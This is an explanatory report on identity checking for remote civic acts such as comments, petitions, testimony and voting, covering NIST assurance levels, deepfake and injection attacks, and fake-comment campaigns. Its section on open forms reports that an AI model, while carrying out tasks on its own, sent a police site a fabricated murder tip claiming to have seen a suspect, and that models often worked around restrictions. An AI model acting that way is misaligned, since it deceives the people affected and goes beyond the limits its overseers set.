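# Identity assurance for remote civic participation when AI can impersonate people

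## Identity checks and the kinds of AI impersonation they face

Identity assurance is the degree of confidence an organisation has that the person using its service is who they claim to be. Public offices long got that confidence by requiring people to appear in person, so that a clerk could compare their face with their driver's licence. People can now comment on proposed rules through a website, testify at hearings by video, sign petitions online, have a notary watch them sign over a webcam and, in some places, vote from home. In these cases, the official sees an image, a file or a login. AI can now generate or alter faces, voices and identity documents convincingly enough to pass for real ones, so the image on the screen is weaker evidence of identity than it used to be. Such video, images and audio are commonly called deepfakes.

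Suppose a resident, Helen Brandt, asks her city council to let her testify by video against a rezoning. The clerk who receives the request might want to know several things about her that are easily confused. Is there a human on the other end? Is she a distinct person, or has she already signed up under other names? Is she eligible, which here might mean that she lives in the city? Is she the named person, Helen Brandt of 14 Mill Street? Is she acting freely, or is someone telling her what to read?

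These questions can have different answers for the same person. A landlord who registers five times is human, but he is still only one person. A visitor from the next county can give her true name and still have no standing to speak as a resident. Someone who uses Brandt's name may be an eligible resident himself. A frightened tenant reading her landlord's script passes every test except the last. An official does not always need a name. A personhood credential shows that its holder is a real and distinct person without revealing which one, which settles the first two questions but not the fourth.

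Most identity technology is designed to answer the fourth question, whether someone is a particular named person, and it answers the first two in the process. Eligibility usually requires a separate decision, and technology can do very little to establish whether someone is acting of their own free will.

### Proofing, then authentication

Identity proofing establishes, usually once, that an applicant is a particular real person. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025), which the US standards institute NIST publishes for federal agencies, divides it into resolution, validation and verification.

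Resolution narrows the claim to one individual. The city's identity provider collects Brandt's name, date of birth, address and a government number, such as her licence number, to distinguish her from the other Helen Brandt across town. Validation checks whether the licence is genuine and whether the motor vehicle department holds a record with the same details. These steps establish that a Helen Brandt with this licence exists, but not yet who is holding the phone.

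Verification closes that gap by tying the applicant to the evidence. Software or a trained agent can compare her face with the portrait on the licence. NIST also lets the provider send a code to her postal address or phone, or have her log in to an account she already holds, such as one at her bank. For this step, it forbids knowledge-based authentication, a quiz on facts from credit and public records. How much of this a service must do depends on which of NIST's three identity assurance levels it has chosen.

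The provider then opens an account for Brandt, links it to a key on her phone, and sends a notice to an address it has already validated. If a stranger has passed the identity check as Helen Brandt, the notice should reach the real Brandt, with instructions for disputing the account.

Authentication comes after proofing. When Brandt wants to testify again in March, she unlocks her phone, the phone uses its key to answer a challenge from the city's server, and the city concludes that whoever controls the key is the person it proofed in January. Nobody looks at the licence again. This makes repeat visits easy, but authentication cannot correct a mistake in proofing, so an impostor who got through in January will also be able to authenticate in March. Authentication shows only control of the key. If Brandt hands the unlocked phone to her son, or lets an AI agent work in her logged-in session,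 the city cannot tell the difference.

### What a selfie-and-document check does

When the applicant is at home and no official is watching, the usual identity check is a photo of an identity document plus a selfie. *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026), a study of commercial products involving the US Department of Homeland Security, describes three components of this check.

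The first component inspects the document. Brandt photographs her licence, and software examines the layout, looks for signs of tampering and compares the barcode data with the printed text. NIST requires live capture at this step so that an applicant cannot upload a file prepared beforehand. The second component, the face matcher, compares her selfie with the portrait on the licence and produces a similarity score. She passes if the score clears a threshold. The third, liveness detection, judges whether a live person is in front of the camera. Passive liveness detection analyses the image or video she has already taken. Active liveness detection asks her to do something, such as blink or turn her head.

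Each component has a narrow purpose, and an attacker needs to beat only the ones that stand in his way. A forger who puts his own photo on a copy of Brandt's licence can pass the face match and the liveness check by showing his own live face. Only the document check, or a comparison with the portrait in the issuer's records, can stop him. A thief with Brandt's genuine licence passes the document check but has to fake her face to pass the face match.

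### The error rates

Every component can wrongly accept an impostor or wrongly reject a legitimate person. ISO/IEC's *Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), the international standard for testing liveness checks, defines the terms for liveness errors, and NIST sets limits on several of the error rates.

| Rate | Errors counted | Out of | NIST limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document false acceptance rate | Fraudulent documents accepted | All fraudulent documents processed | 0.1 |
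| Document false rejection rate | Genuine documents rejected | All genuine documents processed | 0.1 |
| False match rate (FMR) | Pairs of different people that the matcher accepts as one person | All comparisons of different people | 1 in 10,000 |
| False non-match rate (FNMR) | Pairs of images of one person that the matcher rejects | All comparisons of a person with themselves | 1 in 100 |
| Attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) | Attacks of one kind that the liveness check takes for genuine | All attacks of that kind | None |
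| Bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) | Genuine attempts that the liveness check flags as attacks | All genuine attempts | None |
| Impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) | Impostor attacks of one kind that the whole system accepts | All impostor attacks of that kind | Below 0.07 |

A false match rate of 1 in 10,000 means that the check accepts 1 in 10,000 of the frauds who try. It does not give the share of accepted applicants who are frauds, which also depends on how many frauds apply.

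APCER measures how often fakes fool the liveness check alone, while IAPAR measures how often they get through the whole verification system, including the face match. If a printed photo of a stranger fools the liveness check but the matcher rejects the face, it adds to APCER but not to IAPAR. NIST's limit on IAPAR therefore means that fewer than 7 in 100 impostor attempts with a given kind of fake may succeed. Vendors also quote false accept and false reject rates. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that certifies biometric products, defines these over whole transactions in its test rules, *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025). A transaction may include several attempts, so someone accepted on the third selfie does not count as a false rejection.

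Lowering the false non-match rate (FNMR) usually raises the false match rate (FMR), and vice versa, because both depend on where the operator sets the threshold. In an invented example, a face matcher scores 1,000 genuine applicants and 1,000 impostors from 0 to 100. With the threshold at 60, ten genuine applicants score below it and five impostors score above it, so FNMR is 1% and FMR is 0.5%. Raising the threshold to 70 rejects 40 genuine applicants and admits only one impostor, so FNMR rises to 4% and FMR falls to 0.1%. The operator has only moved the threshold within the range where the two groups' scores overlap, without improving the software. A better algorithm or a clearer photo can shrink that overlap and reduce both errors.

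A single error rate is close to meaningless on its own, because a system can lower one rate by raising another. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, part of its face-recognition testing programme, therefore sets each algorithm's threshold to give an overall false match rate of 0.00001 and then counts the false non-matches. For attacks, ISO/IEC sums the impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) and the false reject rate at one fixed threshold. A system that rejected everyone would have an IAPAR of 0 but a false reject rate of 1, for a total of 1.

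The liveness check also involves a trade-off between blocking attacks and accepting genuine users. Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026) tested a prototype on 36 genuine sessions and 72 face-swap attacks in *Not All Challenges Are Equal*. It accepted 2 of the attacks (an APCER of 2.8%) and rejected 4 of the genuine sessions (a BPCER of 11.1%).

An average detection rate over several kinds of attack can mislead. ISO/IEC gives the example of two systems that face ten kinds of fake. System 1 catches every attempt with nine kinds and none with the tenth, for an average of 90%, while System 2 catches 85% of attempts with each kind. System 1 has the better average but is less secure, because an attacker who discovers the tenth kind gets in every time. ISO/IEC also warns that error rates measured on one set of fakes do not carry over to another set, and that a more skilled tester may get higher error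 rates.

Each step of an identity check can wrongly reject honest applicants, so the errors compound. Suppose a service has error rates exactly at NIST's limits for documents and face matches, and its liveness check wrongly flags 3% of genuine people, the benchmark that Howard and colleagues use. If the errors are independent, the service passes 0.9 × 0.99 × 0.97 of genuine applicants on the first try, or about 86%.

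### Ways past the check

In a presentation attack, the impostor presents something false to a real camera, such as a printed photo, a mask or a screen playing a video. In an injection attack, the impostor bypasses the camera and feeds false media to the software that analyses it, for instance through a virtual camera, a driver that other programs treat as an ordinary webcam.

A deepfake can be used in either kind of attack. Playing Brandt's synthetic face on a tablet held up to a phone is a presentation attack, and sending the same clip through a virtual camera is an injection attack. The difference matters to buyers because ISO/IEC's liveness standard covers only attacks at the capture device. ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection*, a proposal for a separate standard, covers injection but not presentation attacks. A good result under the liveness standard therefore does not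 measure how well a product resists injected video. Temoshok and colleagues point out that liveness detection still helps somewhat, since injected media also has to look alive, but they do not consider it sufficient.

Other impostors need no fake media. A thief who tricks Brandt out of her login bypasses proofing and attacks authentication instead. A sister who presents Brandt's real licence and her own live face can pass the document and liveness checks, leaving only the matcher to detect her. Grother, a face-recognition specialist at NIST, lists twins and siblings among the causes of high scores between different people, and notes that twins, triplets and other multiples made up 3.2% of US births in 2022. The FMR is a poor guide to this risk because a real impostor can choose whose licence to borrow. The FIDO Alliance cautions that laboratory comparisons between different people do not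 accurately model real impostor attempts.

Some people willingly lend their identity to someone else. Brandt's neighbour completes the identity proofing with his own licence and face, then hands the account to a lobbyist. Every check has worked correctly, so the fraud will not appear in any error rate. The same is largely true when the applicant is a victim, such as a job seeker persuaded to complete the process by somebody posing as an employer. The FIDO Alliance notes that liveness detection cannot infer a person's intent. For these cases, NIST relies on notices sent to a validated address and on staff trained to spot distress or coercion.

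### What AI makes cheaper

AI has reduced the effort of impersonation most sharply for faces. According to Firc and colleagues, an attacker needs a single public photo, a consumer graphics card and minutes of setup to run a live face swap, and can feed the result into the call through a virtual camera without breaking into a server. Some resemblance still helps, so in their own attacks they matched impostor and victim on gender and ethnic group, because mismatches there most reliably break the swap.

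Forged documents have become cheaper too. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes unit, has seen banks file more reports of suspected deepfake media since 2023, often involving altered or fabricated identity documents. According to the legal news site Consumer Finance Monitor (2024), FinCEN describes generative AI as a low-cost tool for getting past identity checks. The banks' reports cover suspected fraud involving financial accounts, so they are weak evidence of how often anyone fakes an identity to speak at a hearing. Temoshok and colleagues treat AI as a way to carry out or scale up familiar threats. That seems right for civic services, where the worry is often that software could produce plausible applicants in large numbers.

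AI does not make several of the attacks above any easier. The twin needs no software, and neither does the neighbour who lends his account or the landlord who stands behind the laptop. People could already lie about living in the city, although the utility bill that backs up the claim is now easier to forge. An attacker who can synthesize Brandt's face still lacks the key on her phone and the letter in her mailbox. Services that rely entirely on what the camera shows are the most vulnerable.

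The best-known deepfake fraud succeeded when nobody ran an identity check. In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong finance department of Arup, a London-based design firm, received a message that appeared to come from the company's chief financial officer in Britain, asking for a secret transaction. Fortune (2024) reported that he was suspicious but put his doubts aside after a video call with the officer and other colleagues. In *‘Everyone looked real’*, Kong reported from a police briefing that everyone else on the call was fake. According to the South China Morning Post, the employee made 15 transfers to five bank accounts over a week, totaling HK$200 million, or about US$25.6 million.

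The fraudsters deceived an Arup employee on a call, rather than defeating an identity-proofing system. Published accounts mention no document check, face match or liveness check that they had to pass to join the meeting, and Arup said that nobody had compromised its internal systems. If the police are right, the impersonation was also prerecorded. *Combating frauds involving deepfake*, the Hong Kong government's written reply to legislators from June 2024, says that the fraudsters made a recording from public video and audio of the officer, played it in the meeting, ended the meeting under a pretext and sent the remaining instructions by instant message. Firc and colleagues cite the case to show that the threat from live face swaps is real, but a live swap differs from a recording because the person behind it can answer unexpected questions.

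## Deciding how much identity checking a civic act needs

An office should decide how much identity checking a civic act needs before choosing software. Too little checking lets impostors in, and too much turns away people who are entitled to take part. An official can work out the right amount in six steps.

1. Name the act and what follows from it. "Taking part in the rezoning" is too vague, because a resident might watch the hearing, send a comment, testify or sign a petition that forces a vote.
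2. Estimate the harm from one false participant. If an impostor testifies as Helen Brandt, the council loses little, but Brandt may have to explain to her neighbours a speech she never gave.
3. Estimate the harm from thousands. One more letter against a project changes nothing, while ten thousand may convince a council that the whole town objects.
4. Estimate the harm from turning away a real person. Brandt may lose her only chance to speak before the vote.
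5. Ask whether the office can undo the result. A clerk can correct the record of a hearing, but nobody can pick a false ballot out of a box of secret ballots.
6. Decide what the office must know about the participant: that there is a human, that the person is distinct, eligible or the one named, or that the person is acting freely. Ask for proof of that and nothing more.

The office can check identity less at the start if mistakes are easy to find and correct afterwards, but it has to check first if a mistake would be permanent.

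### NIST's risk assessment

US federal agencies must follow a more formal version of this reasoning for every online service, and states and cities may use it too. In the main volume of NIST's guidelines, Temoshok and colleagues divide the work into five steps: describe the service and its users, assess the harm an impostor could do, pick an initial assurance level, adjust it, and keep measuring how well it works. The agency assesses each group of users separately, since someone who files a public comment can do less damage than the clerk who publishes it.

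The second step requires the agency to consider at least five kinds of harm, to the organisation and to anyone else whom a failure would affect. It rates each one Low for a limited effect, Moderate for a serious effect and High for a severe or catastrophic effect, or None if there is no harm. A city clerk might rate the risk of an impostor testifying as Brandt like this:

| NIST's impact category | What an impostor could cause | Rating |
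|---|---|---|
| Degradation of mission delivery | The council hears one false speaker among many | Low |
| Damage to trust, standing or reputation | Neighbours believe that Brandt opposed a project she supports | Moderate |
| Unauthorized access to information | The impostor sees only what the public can see | None |
| Financial loss or liability | No money changes hands | None |
| Danger to life, health or the environment | Nothing | None |

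The clerk then has to combine the ratings into one. NIST allows a high-water mark, which takes the worst rating, here Moderate, and also a weighted average. If the clerk counts None as 0, Low as 1 and Moderate as 2, and weights the categories equally, the average is 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6, which rounds to Low. Low impact leads to IAL1, Moderate to IAL2 and High to IAL3, so the same ratings lead to IAL2 with the high-water mark and IAL1 with the average. NIST requires an organisation to document its method and use it for all its services, which at least stops it from choosing the method after seeing the result.

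Before this mapping, the agency must ask whether it needs identity proofing at all. Temoshok and colleagues say that a service doesn't need it if it can operate without personal information. A service may also be able to accept whatever users say about themselves if false answers would do insignificant harm. Many civic services could skip identity proofing for one of these reasons.

An agency that does need proofing then has to tailor the initial level. It considers how the checks would affect privacy, whether they would create unacceptable barriers, and whether they address the threats it faces. It may raise or lower the level, replace a required control with another that addresses much the same risk, or add controls. NIST does not require the agency to change the level, but it does require the agency to record the initial ratings, the final level, the reasons for any difference and the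 remaining risk in a Digital Identity Acceptance Statement.

Suppose Brandt's clerk starts at IAL2. She finds that some elderly residents lack the documents it requires and that nobody has impersonated a speaker at a council meeting. She could lower the requirement to IAL1, mail a notice to each registered speaker's address before the hearing, and promise to correct the record if somebody objects. In her statement, she would acknowledge that a determined impostor could still get through and that the notice might arrive too late.

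NIST's method fits civic participation imperfectly. Its description of a typical IAL2 service concerns users who can change bank details or see other people's personal information, and someone signing a petition can do neither. Temoshok and colleagues tell agencies to consider scale, but their example is the number of people a transaction affects. For a petition or a comment docket, the number of false participants one person can create is often more worrying. The method also has no separate category for reversibility, although its reputation ratings distinguish short-term from long-term damage. An office using the method should therefore add the harm from thousands of false participants and the possibility of correction to its own list of categories, which NIST permits.

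### Comments on proposed rules

When a US federal agency proposes a rule, the Administrative Procedure Act generally requires it to let interested people submit written data, views or arguments, but does not require those people to identify themselves. Regulations.gov, the portal most agencies use, lets people file as an individual, for an organisation or anonymously, and does not verify names. A federal law against knowingly false statements to the government may cover someone who files under another person's name, but it helps only after somebody notices the impersonation.

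In 2017, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) received more than 22 million comments on its proposal to repeal net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from favouring some traffic over other traffic. The New York Attorney General's office reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake. A campaign funded by the broadband industry produced about 8.5 million comments supporting repeal under the names of real people. It hired lead generators, companies that collect consumers' details for marketers, to find supporters, and many of these companies made up people's consent. A 19-year-old college student filed about 7.7 million comments in favour of the rules. Nextgov/FCW's *Spamming democracy* (2023) describes how he used software to attach computer-generated names and addresses. About 1.6 million more comments were filed under the names of invented people.

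Three lead generators agreed to pay $4.4 million in 2021, and three more companies agreed to pay $615,000 in 2023. Techdirt mocked the 2023 sum in the headline *NY AG Doles Out Wrist Slap Fine To Companies* (2023). The FCC offered people who found comments they had not written under their names only the chance to file another comment giving their real view.

A simple lookup of names and addresses would have caught most of the student's comments, because the people did not exist. It would have missed the industry's comments, which used real people's names and often their correct addresses. Catching those would have required contacting the people themselves. Full proofing would have done that, but it would also have turned away many honest people. About 4 million of the comments were apparently genuine, and at the 14% first-try rejection rate used in the earlier calculation, a selfie-and-document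 check would have stopped more than half a million of them at least once.

The industry's campaign did not need generative AI, and it is not clear how much recent campaigns have needed it. In southern California, opponents of clean-air rules on gas appliances sent the regional air district many emails through CiviClick, a company that advertises AI-powered advocacy tools. According to CleanTechnica's *California lawmakers urge attorney general to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026), the organiser was a consultant affiliated with a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas. Suspicions arose when people wrote to the supposed senders. Five answered one inquiry, and three of them knew nothing about the comments. A Sierra Club campaigner reached four others, none of whom had sent an email. CiviClick denies sending anything without consent or using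 AI to fabricate messages.

The San Francisco Bay Area had a similar case in 2026, over a plan to phase out gas water heaters. Entangled Text's *AI software sent 85 fake letters opposing a California gas* (2026), a post on a writing-software company's blog, reports the San Francisco Chronicle's finding that an AI software company sent at least 85 opposing comments. The newspaper found ten people named on the forms who said they had not authorized them. Ten is a minimum and can't be used to estimate a rate. These cases are good evidence that campaigns use names without consent and weaker evidence that AI wrote the letters, but the remedy for the misuse of names is the same whether or not AI wrote them.

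Officials elsewhere suspect the same thing but have less proof. SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026) describes public officials in several parts of the United States receiving large amounts of seemingly fake feedback against renewable energy. Oliver's *The IRS Can't Tell Who's Real Anymore* reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the IRS cannot reliably tell AI-generated comments from those of real people.

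The California cases suggest an inexpensive check that needs no software. The office asks a random sample of the named commenters whether they wrote in. If one comment in ten uses a name without consent, 30 replies have about a 96% chance (1 − 0.9^30) of including at least one denial. If only one person in twenty replies, the office has to write to 600. It also has to find contact details independently, since an organiser who supplied the names may have supplied the email addresses too. The people who reply may not be typical of the rest, so this method is better for detecting a problem than for measuring it.

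### Does it matter who wrote a comment?

One argument for leaving comments unchecked is that agencies judge them on their content. Steve Balla, who directs a regulatory research centre at George Washington University and co-wrote a 2021 report on mass and computer-generated comments, told Nextgov/FCW that agencies mainly look for new information. If a comment shows that an agency counted the same boilers twice in its cost estimate, the agency has to fix the estimate, whoever or whatever wrote the comment. According to the guidance on Regulations.gov, the comment process is not a vote. On this view, a flood of comments does little more than take up staff reading time, and software can group the duplicates. Identity checks would also burden people who have good reasons, and in the United States a legal right, to speak anonymously.

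This argument is strong for technical federal rules, but it assumes that officials ignore the number of comments, which the people who pay for comment campaigns evidently don't believe. The New York investigation found that the broadband campaign's planners wanted the volume of comments to give the FCC's chairman cover for the repeal. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports that the group behind the opposition in the Bay Area claimed victory after regulators recommended delaying the rules. That doesn't prove the letters caused the delay, but it does show why somebody might want to send more.

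Some agencies have also begun to sort comments in ways that make them easy to count. *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (Lee, 2026) reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses generative AI to judge whether each commenter supports a rule, opposes it or is neutral, and that the Department of Transportation uses AI to categorize comments and detect their sentiment. Sorting may help staff find the arguments, but a finding that 80% of commenters are opposed is meaningless unless each commenter is a separate person.

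Local standing matters for some comments. A woman who tells a planning board that her basement floods whenever the factory discharges water is giving evidence, and its value depends on whether she lives there. The board cannot check her claim from the text alone. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club says in Planning Magazine that as AI comments increase, every comment becomes less credible, so genuine residents lose influence even if officials detect the fakes.

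An office can accept both arguments by checking identity only when it relies on something beyond a comment's content. Anyone may submit a comment, with or without a name. If staff want to cite a total, they first have to check a sample of the named commenters. If the board wants to give weight to residence, it asks people who say they are residents to confirm an address, and still reads the other comments. A bill before the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), H.R. 9643, would require some such policy by giving the head of each agency a year to decide how to post and consider computer-generated and mass comments.

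### Petitions

A petition has no content to judge apart from its demand, and each signature only adds one more person in support. It therefore matters far more that signers are distinct and eligible than it does for people who submit comments. Signers' names matter mainly for checking both.

The UK Parliament's petition site does very little identity checking. A signer gives a name, an email address and a postcode, ticks a box to confirm British citizenship or UK residence, and clicks a link in an email. The government responds to petitions with 10,000 signatures, and Parliament considers those with 100,000 for debate. In 2016, a petition for a second referendum on leaving the European Union drew more than 4 million signatures, and the House of Commons removed about 77,000 as fraudulent. Some of the abuse was easy to spot, because the site's public data showed roughly 39,000 signatures from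 Vatican City, which has about a thousand residents. Staff may have missed other fraudulent signatures, since a more careful abuser would have spread them over ordinary British postcodes.

The European Citizens' Initiative, which lets EU citizens ask the European Commission to propose a law, requires more identity checking. Organisers need a million signatures, with minimum numbers in at least seven member states. The details signers must provide depend on their nationality. Germans give their name, address and date of birth, while Italians and Spaniards give the number of an identity document. Signers can also use a national electronic identity. Each country's authorities then check all or a random sample of their own nationals' signatures and certify how many are valid.

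*Stop Destroying Videogames*, an initiative against publishers disabling games that people have bought, closed in July 2025 with about 1.45 million signatures, of which national authorities accepted about 1.29 million. The gap does not measure fraud, because mistyped document numbers and accidental second signatures are also invalid, though one of the campaigners had warned that people might be submitting false signatures. These checks allow the European system to produce a certified total, whereas the British site can only remove signatures that look suspicious.

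To get that certainty, the European system stores document numbers or birth dates for a million people, and somebody with a stolen list of names and numbers could still sign for everyone on it. Neither system checks signers' faces, which seems reasonable because a false total can at worst lead to a parliamentary debate or a formal reply from the Commission, and elected or appointed officials still decide what to do. A petition that automatically puts a question on the ballot should have stricter checks, and US states that allow such petitions typically have officials compare signatures with the voter roll, often using a sample.

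### Forms open to anyone

Some forms have to accept submissions from people who will never give their names. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an AI model made by Anthropic, submitted a tip to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a Philadelphia police site about unsolved killings. The model claimed to have seen someone matching the description near the street named on the page, but the page contained no description. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages.

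Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting a sensitive form among four kinds of unintended action by its models and says the cases had minimal real-world impact. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that, in the form case, Anthropic's instructions barred the model from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases or submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. It also reports that the model left the name and contact fields empty.

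The tip did no damage to the investigation. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October, and then found it in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded. Anthropic did not notice the tip until 28 September. *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the company's agents also filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the State Department, which processed none of them.

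The Philadelphia tip did not use a stolen identity, so a name check would have had nothing to compare. The police only needed to know whether a human with something to report had written it. Requiring a login might have stopped this model, since its instructions forbade logging in. However, Anthropic says that most of the behaviours it disclosed involved a model working around a restriction instead of stopping. A login would also stop a frightened witness. The six steps favour leaving the form open, because a false tip wastes some of a detective's time, while losing a witness may mean losing the case. Detectives also have to corroborate a tip before they act on it.

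Thousands of false tips would be a bigger problem, because police could miss the real ones among them. The best defence is probably to limit the rate of submissions, sort them well, and check what the filter discards. Published accounts do not explain why the site marked this tip as spam. If it did so because the contact fields were empty, the same rule would discard tips from witnesses who want to remain anonymous, without the police knowing.

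### Levels for common civic acts

The levels below come from applying the six steps, because NIST does not assign levels to particular civic acts. An office with a history of fraud or an unusually vulnerable public could defend a different choice. An act listed as "No proofing" may still need precautions.

| Civic act | What the office needs to know | Defensible level |
|---|---|---|
| Tip to police or inspectors | That a human sent it, if the office can find out without deterring witnesses | No proofing; rate limits and human review of discarded tips |
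| Comment on a proposed rule | Nothing, if staff use only the content; that commenters are distinct and really sent it, if staff cite totals | No proofing; messages to a sample of named commenters |
| Comment that relies on living nearby | That the person is eligible, meaning resident | No proofing to submit; an address check before the office gives weight to residence |
| Petition for a reply or debate | That signers are distinct and eligible | No proofing; confirmed email and a search for odd patterns |
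| Petition that forces a ballot question | That signers are distinct, eligible and the people named | IAL1, or a match against the voter roll with sampling |
| Testimony by live video | That the speaker is the person named, and eligible if only residents may speak | IAL1 with notice to the speaker's address; IAL2 for sworn testimony |
| Remote notarization | That the signer is the person named and is acting freely | IAL2, plus whatever the state's notary law requires |
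| Remote ballot | That the voter is distinct, eligible, the person named and acting freely | IAL2 at the least; IAL3 if the office rates the impact High |

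## Choosing an identity assurance level and meeting its requirements

An office that picks IAL1 or IAL2 for an act also decides which documents people will need and what they will have to do with them. Temoshok and colleagues set out the requirements in SP 800-63A-4, the identity-proofing volume of NIST's guidelines, which was released in July 2025 and replaced a 2017 version. Most offices will buy the checks from an identity provider, which NIST requires to document how it meets each level and to share that description with the offices relying on it. The description is worth reading because two providers can both offer IAL2 and be vulnerable to quite different impostors.

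### Fair, strong and superior evidence

NIST sorts identity evidence into three strengths. All evidence must include the person's name, be delivered to that person by a controlled route such as the post, and have security features that make it hard to copy.

Fair evidence, such as a phone account, bank account or student card, only requires the issuer to have followed formal procedures for checking who the person was. Strong evidence, such as a plastic driver's licence, requires written procedures under regular outside oversight, plus a facial image or another biometric. Superior evidence, such as US passports and mobile driver's licences (mDLs), also requires the issuer to have enrolled the holder in an attended session and added a digital signature, which lets a computer detect any change to the data.

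The provider must check the signature to benefit from it. If Helen Brandt photographs the picture page of her passport and nothing reads the chip, the passport counts as strong evidence at most.

At every level, the provider must also check the applicant's details, including a government identifier such as her licence number. It can check them against an authoritative source, such as the motor vehicle department, or a credible one, such as a regulated company that compiles records from several places.

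### No proofing and IAL1

An office that requires no identity proofing does not have to link a participant to a real person. It can still confirm particular details, as a planning board does when it checks a commenter's address. The provider may also open an account under a pseudonym, so that someone can return as the same participant without giving a name.

IAL1 requires one piece of evidence. Strong and superior evidence always qualify, and fair evidence qualifies if it has a portrait or the provider can validate it digitally. The provider must establish that the evidence is genuine, either by checking its digital security features or by having software or a trained agent inspect the physical ones. It then ties the applicant to the evidence in one of these ways:

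- The applicant returns a code that the provider sent to a postal address or phone number associated with the evidence.
- She reports a value that the provider attached to a tiny payment into her bank account.
- She logs in, with two factors, to an account related to the evidence.
- Software or a trained agent compares her face with the portrait on the evidence or in the issuer's records.

A provider can therefore run IAL1 without ever seeing the applicant's face.

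Suppose Brandt wants to testify by video and the clerk asks for IAL1. She enters her name, date of birth, address and licence number. She doesn't have to show the licence, because the provider needs only its number. The provider confirms that the phone account is hers, checks her other details against motor vehicle records, and checks death records in case somebody is using a dead person's identity. Then it texts her a code of at least six digits, which expires after ten minutes. When she enters the code, the provider opens her account and sends the notice of proofing.

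An impostor who bought Brandt's personal details after a data breach could fill in the form but would not receive the code. NIST aims IAL1 at this kind of attacker, and at people who invent identities or enrol in bulk with scripts. In the net neutrality case, the lead generators would have needed the codes sent to millions of phones and mailboxes.

IAL1 is weaker against someone who targets Brandt. An attacker might persuade her phone company to move her number to his SIM card (a SIM swap). He would then receive the code, and possibly the notice too, because NIST lets the provider send the notice to a phone number. NIST recommends that providers check for a recent SIM swap but does not require it. The office can ask the provider to mail the notice instead, which costs little.

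IAL1 also does not guarantee that participants are distinct when an office accepts accounts from several providers. A provider that allows multiple accounts per person must track all accounts sharing a government identifier, but it cannot see another provider's customers. Someone who enrols with two providers could sign a petition twice unless the office compares identifiers itself. A provider may also look for duplicates by comparing each new face with all the faces it has enrolled. NIST allows false alarms in up to 1 in 1,000 such searches, so enrolling a million signers could produce 1,000 false alarms. A human must review each alarm before the provider turns anyone away.

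### The routes to IAL2

IAL2 requires one superior piece of evidence, two strong pieces, or one strong piece and one fair piece. Unless the applicant is on site with an agent, the provider must link the applicant to every piece of evidence presented. NIST groups the permitted methods for doing this into three pathways and recommends that providers offer more than one.

| Evidence | Non-biometric pathway | Digital evidence pathway | Biometric pathway |
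|---|---|---|---|
| Fair, such as a phone account | Return a code sent to a validated postal address or phone number, or have an agent compare the applicant's face with a portrait | Return a code sent to the phone, report the value of a tiny payment, or log in to the account with two factors | Software compares the applicant's face, or another biometric, with the evidence or the issuer's records |
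| Strong, such as a plastic driver's licence | Return a code mailed to the postal address on the evidence, or have an agent compare faces | Log in, with two factors, to an account related to the evidence | Same as for fair evidence |
| Superior, such as an mDL or passport | Same as for strong evidence | Unlock the device holding the evidence and present its signed data | Same as for fair evidence |

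The name "non-biometric pathway" is misleading, because NIST uses it for any route without an automated comparison, including one where an agent compares Brandt's selfie with her licence by eye. The agent can do this on a live video call or later, from stored images. If the agent does it later, the provider must also use liveness detection and check that a physical document was in front of the camera.

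People who don't want to show their faces have fewer choices. If Brandt has a plastic licence and a phone, she can photograph the licence and return two codes, one texted to the phone and one mailed to the address on the licence. If she has an mDL, she can unlock her phone and send the signed data, without using a camera or providing other evidence. A US passport is less convenient because it has no printed address for a mailed code, and NIST notes that holders cannot unlock e-passports as they can mDLs, so the provider has to compare faces. An applicant may also log in to an account related to strong evidence, but all of NIST's examples of strong evidence are physical cards, so it is unclear how many people could do this.

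Suppose the council takes sworn testimony in March and asks for IAL2. Brandt logs in with the strongest method on her account, and the provider adds to the evidence it already has. Her phone account is fair evidence, so adding a licence will meet the evidence requirement. She photographs the licence during the session, and software checks that it is genuine. The code she returned in January tied her to the phone but not to the licence, so she still has to show that the licence is hers. She can do this by taking a selfie, meeting an agent by video, or asking for a code by post.

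A mailed code is valid for 21 days in the contiguous United States. The letter may take several days to arrive, so an office that offers this option should open registration a couple of weeks before the hearing. NIST also recommends a trusted referee for people who cannot complete the usual process.

NIST intends IAL2 to stop everything that IAL1 stops, as well as targeted attacks, simple forgeries, stolen documents and common forms of social engineering. Its effectiveness depends on the route. Brandt's adult son, who lives with her, could pick up her phone, licence and mail. A selfie check would probably stop him, but an outsider with a good face swap might get past it. Temoshok and colleagues consider the mailed code a reasonable deterrent to mass fraud, partly because it delays the attacker's reward. They also warn that relatives and close associates can intercept the letter, and that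 a fraudster can have mail forwarded.

For sworn testimony, where the likely impostor is a stranger, the mailed code may be the safer route. For a remote ballot it is probably worse, since a relative might want to vote in someone's place. The office can find out which route a person took, because NIST requires the provider to record the pathway and make it available. For the non-biometric pathway, the record must also show whether the provider used a mailed code or a visual comparison. An office could accept IAL2 generally but ask voters who used a mailed code to complete one more check.

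### IAL3 requires a visit

IAL3 requires the same evidence as IAL2, but the applicant must go to a place the provider controls, where a trained agent attends the session. A mailed or texted code is no longer enough. The provider must compare the applicant's face or another biometric with the strongest piece of evidence, and the agent checks the body part the sensor reads for materials such as putty or glue. The provider also keeps a biometric sample and gives the applicant her first login key, or enrols one she already owns, during an on-site session.

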